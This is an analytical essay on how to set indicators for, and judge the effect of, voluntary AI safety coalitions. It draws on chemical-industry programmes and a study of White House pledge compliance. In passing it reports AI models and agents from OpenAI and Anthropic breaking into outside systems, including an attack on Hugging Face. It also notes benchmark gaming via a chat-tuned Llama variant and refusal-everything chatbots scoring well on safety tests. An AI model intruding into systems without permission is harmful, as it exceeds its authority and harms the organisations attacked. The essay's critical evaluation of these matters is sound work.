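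A measure of safety would be closer to a count of how often a company's models entered outside systems without permission. The Accord's passage about hacking is specific enough to support such a count. But the count depends on incidents being detected, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into in the summer of 2026 never noticed. A company with poor monitoring would therefore report fewer incidents than a careful one. This is probably one reason coalitions measure process instead. A member can fully control whether it hires an auditor, and everyone can see the result within weeks.

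### Turning the auditor clause into indicators

A *success indicator* is an observable fact that members agree will count as progress towards a goal. The Accord's clause on external auditors doesn't yet provide one. The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer whose only safeguard against biological misuse was a list of forbidden words could pass if the list worked as intended. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complains more generally that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. As NDTV Profit noted, the Accord also leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. It doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

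Here are three indicators that the signatories could adopt instead, from weakest to strongest. The specific numbers are invented.

| Indicator | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The company has publicly named an auditor in which it owns no stake |
| Access and publication | The auditor can examine training records, internal tests and logs of deployed models, and can publish its conclusions without the company's approval |
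| Repair | The company fixes 90% of serious findings within 60 days, and the auditor confirms each fix |

Few companies would resist an indicator of whether they have appointed an auditor, since all six have already agreed to hire one. Nvidia might argue that it is mainly a chip maker and has less to audit. The indicator's weakness is that it doesn't measure the auditor's work.

Access and publication would meet much more resistance. In the MeriTalk article *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure said auditors need to know what data a company used to train its models, how the models changed over time and what they did once deployed. Google and Meta would probably object that these records contain trade secrets.

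OpenAI has a more specific reason to worry about publication. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued it over an attack that its agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. An auditor's published findings could become evidence in the lawsuit or the investigation.

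Anthropic would probably object least to this indicator. In October 2026, it announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, so even these terms fall short of publication without approval. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

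Of the three indicators, only the repair indicator requires a company to change its safeguards. It would be hardest on companies that publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they can't fix copies that other people have already downloaded. Nvidia publishes weights, and Meta has often done so. A company close to releasing a model would also dislike a rule that might delay the release. Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI announced in the week of the Accord that it would hold back its GPT 6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, but it made that decision itself. Anthropic might resist this indicator more than the previous one, because an auditor with better access would find more for it to fix.

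Different companies are likely to object to different indicators. If the signatories need unanimity, each can remove the indicator it likes least, and only the appointment indicator would remain.

### Two technical agreements

Members agree more easily on precise goals and measures when the subject is technical and none of them profits from the harm they want to prevent. No AI company makes money by helping people build biological weapons, so the Frontier Model Forum was able to publish its brief on biosafety thresholds in May 2025 with the backing of six competitors.

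A threshold of this kind has to specify whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and how much better they do it than they could without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "high" threshold at meaningful help for novices, people with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It compared that help with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is important because if a company compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, every model might seem to add only a little, even as the total danger grew. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar threshold, for people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree.

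All six Forum members had published their own safety frameworks by February 2025, so the brief probably recorded an agreement that already largely existed. The brief was still useful because a newcomer or a government could learn from one document roughly where the leading companies set their thresholds. But each company still ran its own tests and decided for itself whether a model had crossed its threshold. In the same month as the brief, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards under its own policy because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It would very likely have done the same without the Forum.

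MLCommons, the consortium that builds shared tests, had a harder task with its AILuminate benchmark because it would grade its members' products. Its working group included engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil society representatives. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how a chatbot responds to thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. The group had to decide how many bad answers a chatbot could give and still earn a respectable grade.

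The members settled on five grades, most of which compare a chatbot with a reference built from small models that anyone can download. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the test had 12,000 prompts and the reference answered 1% of them badly.

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Bad answers to less than 0.1% of prompts | Fewer than 12 |
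| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 360 |

A "good" grade therefore means that a chatbot is about as safe as small models that were already available, not that anyone has worked out how many bad answers the public should tolerate. At launch, no chatbot earned "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were rated "very good", and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated "good".

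A relative scale has advantages, even though it can look as if the developers arranged decent grades for themselves. Nobody knew what an acceptable absolute rate would be, and developers might have refused to use a test that failed every product. MLCommons can also make the scale stricter by updating the reference as models improve. The "excellent" grade is a fixed target, which the participating companies accepted even though none of their models could reach it. The resulting measure is much more precise than anything in the Accord, since two people who run the test on the same chatbot should get roughly the same grade.

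### Whose harms count

Both technical agreements concern harms that companies were already willing to discuss. If a group has other priorities, a coalition may never address them.

Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI is the clearest example of members disagreeing about goals. Its resignation letter complained that the Partnership hadn't encouraged member companies to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition, which was never likely to win consensus because Amazon and Microsoft, both founding partners, sold the technology. In February 2020 the Partnership had instead published an explanation of how such systems work, which companies and campaigners could both accept.

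The Partnership never promised to campaign for bans, and non-profits do hold half the seats on its board. Those seats let them block a proposal, but they are of limited use to a group that wants the companies to stop doing something against their will, as Access Now did. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed, public anger moved three of the Partnership's founders within days. IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until there was a federal law.

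*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting that the Centre for Communication Governance hosted with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Participants broadly agreed on goals such as transparency and preventing harm, but not on which harms should come first, a disagreement one participant called a "tyranny of small differences". People in prominent technology and policy circles often use "safety" to refer to extreme future risks. Many participants, especially those from the Global South, used it to refer to harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and misinformation.

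Differences among members matter when a coalition has to choose what to measure. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not discrimination or misinformation. A company could fulfil it fully even if its chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who write in Hindi. Participants at the meeting also objected that a few frontier developers dominate discussion of which risks are acceptable, and that people who work with victims of online harm rarely have a meaningful part in it.

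Tewari and Hickok report that speakers proposed working together on the harms that communities face now instead of waiting for agreement on concepts. This resembles the approach of Stix and Maas, but they look for actions that both camps support for their own reasons, whereas putting present harms first gives one camp what it wanted. The speakers' other suggestions were more neutral. They wanted coalitions to track how many organisations adopt safety frameworks, expand independent evaluation and report measurable progress instead of restating principles. Members who rank harms differently could still publish separate figures for each harm, so that success with one does not hide failure with another.

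### When an indicator becomes a target

Even a well-chosen indicator can lose its value once members try to score well on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. An indicator usually stands in for something harder to measure, and the two tend to move together when nobody is aiming at the indicator. Once a good score brings rewards, members look for the easiest way to get one, which may have little to do with the original goal.

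In April 2025, for example, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model came second on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta had tuned that version for conversation. When LMArena later ranked the version that Meta released to the public, it came 32nd. Meta had described the submitted model as an experimental chat version, so it hadn't entirely hidden the difference, but anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model.

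MLCommons anticipated part of this problem. It keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret and publishes a separate set for practice, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. Another weakness is harder to fix. AILuminate counts bad answers and doesn't test whether a chatbot is useful, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would earn "excellent". Users would abandon that chatbot, possibly for a less safe one.

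The repair indicator for auditors has a similar weakness. Suppose Company A lets its auditor see everything. The auditor finds 40 serious problems and the company fixes 32 of them within 60 days, so it scores 80% and misses the 90% target. Company B shows its auditor very little. The auditor finds five serious problems, the company fixes them all, and it scores 100%. Company B scores higher even though Company A fixed more than six times as many problems. If the signatories adopted the repair indicator without the one on access, they would reward companies for restricting what their auditors can see. Companies could also press auditors to call a serious finding "moderate", which would be hard to detect unless somebody outside the company could read the findings.

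## What evidence can show that a coalition worked

American chemical plants cut their toxic emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. For most of that time, the industry's main trade association ran Responsible Care, a voluntary programme for safer and cleaner operations. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the programme's members with non-members and found no sign that members had improved faster, so the overall cut is not good evidence that the programme worked.

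Anyone judging an AI coalition has the same difficulty in establishing the counterfactual.

### Five levels of evidence

The table ranks evidence from weak to strong. The invented examples concern a coalition that wants to stop AI models from helping people build biological weapons.

| Level | Example | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Members' experts met 12 times | The coalition exists only on paper | The meetings produced nothing |
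| Output | The coalition published a common test | The experts only talked | Nobody uses the test |
| Adoption | Five of six members run the test before every release | Members ignored the test | They already ran a similar one, or the test misses real dangers |
| Changed outcome | Members' models give less dangerous help than two years ago | Safety stayed the same or got worse | A new law or better technology caused the change |
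| Change caused by the coalition | Members improved more than similar companies outside, and no other difference explains the gap | The change would have happened anyway | The coalition might not have the same effect on other companies or risks |

Evidence is needed at every level, even when it is strong at one. For example, if members' models became safer but no member ran the common test, the test can't be the reason.

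Older coalitions have rarely collected the kind of evidence at the bottom of the table. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, reviewed 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set human rights standards, including Fairtrade, the Forest Stewardship Council and one technology body, the Global Network Initiative. It looked for evidence of impact among the 20 oldest and found that only five had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. Initiatives often cited the number of factories audited or countries covered as "impact", although these are activities.

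MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed. Its figures on measurement support a narrower conclusion, since an initiative that never measured its effects may still have had some. The review also drew on hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of rules, and it pointed to factories that collapsed or caught fire after auditors had inspected them. Those disasters show that audits can miss deadly dangers, but without a comparison group, MSI Integrity couldn't determine how many such disasters would have happened without audits.

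ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards bodies, welcomed the research but thought it should have distinguished more between initiatives. ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report* points to a website with more than 700 studies of such standards and similar schemes. ISEAL has an obvious interest in whether such schemes are found to work, and the number of studies doesn't show how good they are. When the literature was much smaller, *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found benefits.

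### How a coalition can look better than it is

Companies that report on themselves can choose what to include. The US Department of Energy once ran a voluntary register in which companies recorded their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, cites research showing that participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. A company with ten power stations could do this without false figures by reporting only the three where emissions fell. Similarly, an AI company could publish results for its best-protected model and leave out the others.

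A *selection effect* is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. It can make a coalition look better or worse in a simple comparison of the two groups. Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business, while *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, attracted cleaner companies, which then improved further. An evaluator therefore has to measure the difference at the start. For the Frontier Model Forum, it probably favours members because of the entry criteria.

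Members may also take credit for changes they made before joining. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency later announced that releases had fallen by half, but the 1988 baseline meant companies could count cuts made before the programme existed.

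Researchers still disagree about what 33/50 achieved. Coglianese and Nash describe one study that credited it with a reduction of about 28% in its first three years, and another that found companies had made most of the cuts before it began. A third study removed two ozone-depleting chemicals from the data because an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required companies to phase them out. The programme's apparent benefit in the chemical industry then disappeared. An evaluator of the Frontier Model Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds would need to make similar checks, since all six members had published safety frameworks before the brief came out.

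A useful evaluation would report how often each promise applied, because a company can keep a promise without ever having to act on it. Suppose ten AI companies promise to delay any model that crosses a danger threshold. Only two of them build such a model, and one of those two delays its release. The coalition could announce that nine of the ten companies kept their promise, even though only half of the companies that faced a difficult choice did so.

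Secrecy can hide both failures and successes. If members quietly agree to ignore a rule, outsiders may never find out. If a shared warning stops a serious attack, the companies may have good reasons not to describe the attack, so the coalition gets no credit. A lack of public evidence should make people less confident that the coalition worked or that it failed, unless the coalition could easily have published evidence and chose not to.

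### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

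The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Like the December deadlines under the White House Accord, the practices mostly concerned process. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study it had not expelled any member for falling short.

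King and Lenox had unusually good data because American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by the difference between its actual emissions and those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Comparing tonnes alone would have been unfair to large plants and to those that make inherently dirty products.

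Members started with worse scores than non-members and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. It is fairly safe to say the study found no benefit from membership, but it didn't establish that membership made companies worse.

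King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. One possible explanation is that the programme pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them. In that case, comparing members with non-members would count one of the programme's benefits against it. Evaluations of the Frontier Model Forum could have the same problem if companies outside it adopt its published guidance.

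Another weakness of the data is that members may have measured their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also left out accidents, which King and Lenox thought too rare to reveal much about a company. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used more years of data and reported in 2013 that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. If both results are right, Responsible Care failed on pollution, the easiest measure to obtain, but succeeded on accidents, which are closer to the disaster that inspired it. An AI coalition could be misjudged in the same way if it is evaluated only on figures that happen to be public.

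The industry replied to the original study that the programme had changed. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article about King's work from his own university, says that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. So the finding applies to Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s, when members graded themselves.

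### ISO 14001, a programme with auditors

ISO 14001 also regulates process and sets no limits on pollution. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental effects, make somebody responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. The main difference from the early Responsible Care is that an outside auditor normally checks the system every year. Setting up the system and getting the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

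*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examines whether certified factories obeyed the law more often. It covers 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of them certified by December 2001, and counts the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules.

Certified facilities broke the rules 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Yet Potoski and Prakash concluded that certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 25 days a year.

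The larger figure comes from their correction for selection. They first used each factory's record in 1995 and 1996, along with its size, emissions, inspections and neighbourhood, to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate. Then they estimated the effect of certification while allowing for hidden factors that might influence both joining and compliance. According to this model, the factories that joined would have done considerably worse than average without certification. This is plausible, because factories were more likely to join if they had more inspections, or if their records were middling rather than perfect or terrible.

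But the correction accounts for most of the result. It assumes things about factors nobody observed, and it also assumes that a factory's emissions affect whether it seeks a certificate but don't directly affect whether it breaks the rules. Potoski and Prakash defend the second assumption by arguing that clean air law mostly prescribes equipment and record-keeping, and they got similar results from several other models. They also counted a factory that received its certificate in late 2001 as certified for the whole two years, so they may have credited the certificate with some months of compliance that came before it.

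I trust the direction of this result more than its size. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a later book by Prakash and Potoski, reported that certified facilities also polluted less on average. But Coglianese and Nash put the difference in compliance at only about a week, and note that Prakash and Potoski themselves called the reduction in pollution "not a very large improvement".

Potoski and Prakash estimated a smaller benefit when they looked only at facilities with perfect past records, at 6.5 percentage points instead of 7.7. Admitting only companies with good safety processes protects a coalition's reputation but leaves less room to improve its members' safety.

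Two studies aren't enough to show whether outside audits made the difference, especially as one measured pollution and the other compliance with the law. Meta-analyses allow a broader comparison by combining the results of many studies. A 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did not, on the whole, improve more than non-participants, and that programmes in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether its members' environmental performance improved.

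These results suggest that the contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 is more than a coincidence. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct flaws in the studies it includes. If stricter programmes also attract more committed companies, and the original studies corrected for this badly, the combined result will still overstate the effect of the rules. Coglianese and Nash conclude that even successful voluntary programmes usually have small effects, and that they work best when companies fear regulation.

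### Club theory

Potoski and Prakash use *club theory*, which they adapted from the economist James Buchanan, to explain why a company would pay for an audit that might uncover its own violations. A club good, such as an uncrowded golf course, is something that many members can enjoy at once but that outsiders can't have. For ISO 14001, the club good is the certificate's reputation. One factory manager told Potoski and Prakash that the local newspaper had published a favourable article about the certificate, and another flew an ISO 14001 flag.

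A voluntary club must offer members a benefit that outsiders lack, or companies will have no reason to do the work that membership requires. It must also stop members from *shirking*, which means enjoying the club's reputation without doing that work. If shirkers go unpunished, the reputation becomes worthless and the honest members lose their reason to stay. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the worst companies may join to hide among better ones, and that some companies may stay outside while still benefiting from the industry's improved image.

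The theory explains early Responsible Care quite well. Because the public judged the whole industry together, any improvement in its reputation would have helped non-members too. Members also graded themselves, so a company could shirk with little risk. Under ISO 14001, by contrast, each factory had its own certificate and was checked by an outside auditor.

The EPA's Performance Track is harder for club theory to explain. It offered public recognition and less frequent inspections to facilities that promised to do more than the law required, so it had a clear benefit for members and conditions for entry. But the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than their industry average, and that many missed their commitments. The theory becomes difficult to disprove if every failure is taken to show that the benefits were too small or the checks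 too weak, though a defender could fairly point out that this programme didn't enforce its conditions. ISO 14001 is also an imperfect example, because it had no obvious way to punish members and didn't require them to show any improvement in compliance.

A fairer test is to grade a programme's benefits and checks before looking at its results. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014) took a step towards this in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* by examining the rules of more than 400 programmes. Flankova and colleagues' findings also support the theory's claims about checks. There is less evidence on how large the benefit to members needs to be.

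Strict conditions can discourage companies from joining. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which programmes that offer the largest benefits tend to demand the most and so attract the fewest members. At its peak, Performance Track had about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. A programme's total effect depends on how many companies join as well as how much each one changes. If companies are of equal size, a strict club that cuts pollution by 10% at ten companies achieves the same total reduction as a lax one that cuts it by 1% at a hundred.

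In AI, a shared warning about an attack is a club good, because all the members can use it at once and non-members don't receive it. This gives developers a reason to join that doesn't depend on public opinion. It also creates a conflict that ISO 14001 didn't have. Withholding warnings makes membership more valuable but leaves non-members' models open to the same attack. A coalition that cared only about safety would send urgent warnings to everyone and find another way to reward its members.

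### How far the findings carry over to AI

All of these errors also apply to AI companies, which can report selectively, join because they were already careful, and take credit for old practices, just as chemical companies could. The finding about self-assessment probably applies too, since it depends on what companies do when nobody checks rather than on anything specific to the chemical industry.

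The size of any effect found in the chemical industry doesn't carry over to AI. Factories release pollution all year and must by law report the amount, and a pound of arsenic was as toxic in 1996 as in 1987. AI risk has no comparable public record, and the models change every few months. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

There are also too few companies for a strong statistical comparison. Suppose a researcher ranks eight developers by safety, six of them members of the Frontier Model Forum and two outsiders. If membership made no difference, the outsiders would still finish in the bottom two places in one case out of 28, or 3.6% of the time. That is the strongest possible result in the members' favor, and it would barely pass the usual 5% test for ruling out chance. If even one member ranked below either outsider, the result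 would fail the test. A passing result also wouldn't show whether the members were already safer before they joined.

### Contribution analysis

When an experiment isn't practical, as here, evaluators can use the method proposed in *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008). They check whether each step in the coalition's theory of change happened and whether something else could explain it, instead of comparing members with outsiders.

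On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010) explains that contribution analysis infers cause when the evidence shows four things together: the programme had a reasoned theory of change, it carried out its planned activities, the expected steps followed, and other influences were either ruled out or had their contribution recognised.

*Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from the evaluation consultancy Itad, divides the work into six steps. The example below applies them to a change the Partnership on AI has reported, Google DeepMind's adoption of the Partnership's recommendations on data enrichment work. The details are hypothetical.

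1. The evaluator sets a question: did the recommendations help to improve conditions for the people who label DeepMind's data?
2. She writes down the theory of change. The company turns the recommendations into internal rules, managers put the rules into contracts, and workers get better pay and clearer instructions. She also lists rival explanations, such as bad press or rising wages.
3. She gathers existing evidence, including dated drafts of the rules and contracts from before and after.
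4. She writes a first version of the story and asks sceptics to find its weakest point.
5. She looks for more evidence there, perhaps by interviewing workers whom the company didn't select.
6. She revises the story, or abandons it.

The most useful evidence is evidence that would be different if something other than the coalition had caused the change. If the old contracts already contained the main terms, the recommendations can't have introduced them. If the new rules repeat unusual wording from the recommendations, and the contracts changed soon afterwards, press coverage is an unlikely explanation. The evaluator might conclude that DeepMind already wanted to improve conditions and that the recommendations made the change faster and more thorough.

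She couldn't say how much faster. Itad warns that the method isn't suited to measuring return on investment or attribution, meaning how much of a result is due to one cause. The method also depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. People inside a coalition usually like accounts in which it mattered, and an evaluator who doesn't think of the right rival explanation won't look for evidence of it. Contribution analysis therefore provides stronger evidence than a list of adopted practices but weaker evidence than a good comparison. For a coalition of six companies, it may often be the best method available.

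### When the disaster is rare

Contribution analysis still requires an outcome to explain, and the most important outcomes for AI safety are disasters that have not happened. Suppose that without a coalition, there would be a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, or about one incident every 25 years. If ten years pass without an incident after the coalition starts work, evaluators have to determine whether it helped.

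If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of 0.04 a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−0.04*t*). At the usual 5% significance level, we can reject the hypothesis that nothing improved only when this chance falls to 0.05, which takes about 75 years without an incident (ln 20 / 0.04).

| Years without an incident | Chance if nothing improved (4% a year) | Chance if the coalition halved the risk (2% a year) |
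|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 82% |
| 25 | 37% | 61% |
| 50 | 14% | 37% |
| 75 | 5% | 22% |

Ten years without an incident are therefore almost worthless as evidence, because they would be likely whether or not the coalition worked. Even a coalition that halved the risk would have only a 22% chance of getting through 75 years without an incident (last column), so most such coalitions would never produce the evidence the test requires. One disaster wouldn't show that a coalition had failed either, because one that halved the risk would still have an 18% chance of at least one incident in its first ten years.

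A real coalition is harder to judge than this example because nobody knows what the rate would be without it, and that rate is unlikely to stay constant for 75 years while the technology changes.

One solution is to count *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's computer system and leaving without changing anything. If near misses were 100 times as common as serious incidents, there would be about four a year, or 12 in three years. If the coalition recorded only six in that time, the evidence of improvement would come after three years instead of 75, because the chance of six or fewer would be just under 5% if nothing had improved.

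As with successful attacks, better monitoring can raise the count of near misses even as safety improves, but an outside assessor can correct for this by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the company notices. Suppose a company reports 10 near misses one year and 12 the next, and notices 25 of 50 staged incidents in the first year and 40 of 50 in the second. Those detection rates, 50% and 80%, suggest that the true number of near misses fell from about 20 to 15 even though the reported number rose. Near misses are also useful evidence only if they have the same causes as disasters. Better passwords, for example, might stop most break-ins by AI agents without making a model any less likely to help someone make a pathogen.

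Testers can measure a safeguard's strength without waiting for an accident. Suppose they attack a model 1,000 times and succeed 50 times, and a year later they attack its successor with equally difficult methods and succeed 20 times. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. However, testers can try only the attacks they think of, and nobody knows exactly how a lower success rate translates into fewer disasters. The lower rate shows that a safeguard got stronger, which is a changed outcome, but not that the coalition was responsible.

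A coalition could get the strongest kind of evidence from only two companies by comparing warnings instead of companies. Suppose one member finds 100 minor weaknesses in a year. The coalition passes on 50 of them immediately, chosen at random, and the other 50 after two weeks. If a second member fixes both groups equally soon after their discovery, the early warnings made no difference. If it fixes the first group ten days sooner, the early warnings caused the gain, because random choice removes the selection effect. The second member would stay exposed to half of the weaknesses for longer than necessary, so the coalition should try this only with weaknesses that could do little harm in two weeks.

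## Whether companies kept their joint pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report on their limitations. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system for monitoring the promises, so outsiders had to check whether the companies kept them.

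*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept their pledges. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents the companies had released by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

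The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The evidence is now almost two years old, so these scores are a poor guide to what any company does today.

Small differences between companies mean little. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, before the whole team discussed the rest. Two people who answered "yes" at random half the time would agree on about 50%, so 75.6% is respectable, but the scoring still depended considerably on judgement. Anthropic finished one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points, behind OpenAI, so a single changed decision could have made them equal.

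### Where companies did well and badly

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or visual models |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
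| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Nine companies shared information with other companies |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% | Seven companies showed that they did this internally |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
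| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the study's abstract gives 17% and its body 22.9%. The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings still contains both. The software firm Palantir accounts for the whole difference. It has all three points for weight security in the detailed scores, but the text lists it among 11 companies with none. The 16 companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) if Palantir's three are counted, or eight (17%) if they are not, and weight security comes last either way.

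The highest average, for watermarking, is also misleading because companies that make no audio or visual models mostly passed its indicators automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Companies could earn credit on the information-sharing pledge without showing that they had shared information. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum where they could share it, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the Institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through the consortium. Joining the consortium required little effort, and for the other 14 companies, membership is the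 only public sign that they worked with the government on this commitment.

The scoring was also lenient because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. The pledge said only that companies would work on "protecting children", so the researchers had to decide what would be enough.

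The pledge's scope was also odd. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company that never overtook its rivals could have argued that the pledge didn't apply to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company's flagship model whether or not the pledge covered it, so a low score doesn't always mean that the company broke its promise.

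A high score doesn't prove that the pledge worked. The researchers searched for evidence from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so companies could earn points for practices they already had, much as they could in the 33/50 programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing such a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

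In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep their pledges, and six replied. Wang and colleagues note that she, like them, found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

### Did the Frontier Model Forum make a difference?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, while the ten other companies averaged 40.7%.

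All six Forum members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the Forum may not deserve the credit for their record. The companies with close enough ties to the White House to sign in July 2023 were mostly large, well staffed and already working on the most powerful models. The Forum also required safety guidelines for entry, so its members had a head start.

Inflection, the only company that signed in July 2023 and stayed outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, about half the members' average. This is weak evidence that the Forum helped, because it comes from a single company that had few people left to carry out the promises. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

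Membership also earned points directly. One indicator was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. The six members and Stability AI met it, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Without that indicator, members would have averaged 73.6% and the others 41.7%, so the gap would shrink only from about 34 points to 32. Dropping the indicator on sharing information with other companies as well would leave a gap of about 30.

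Some evidence suggests that the Forum did help. Five of its six members had published safety evaluations of their models, compared with none of the ten other companies. Evaluations are one of the Forum's main subjects, and its technical reports are meant to help companies put safety frameworks into practice. The four founders averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined seven months before the cut-off, each scored 67%. This difference would be expected if membership gradually improved a company's practices.

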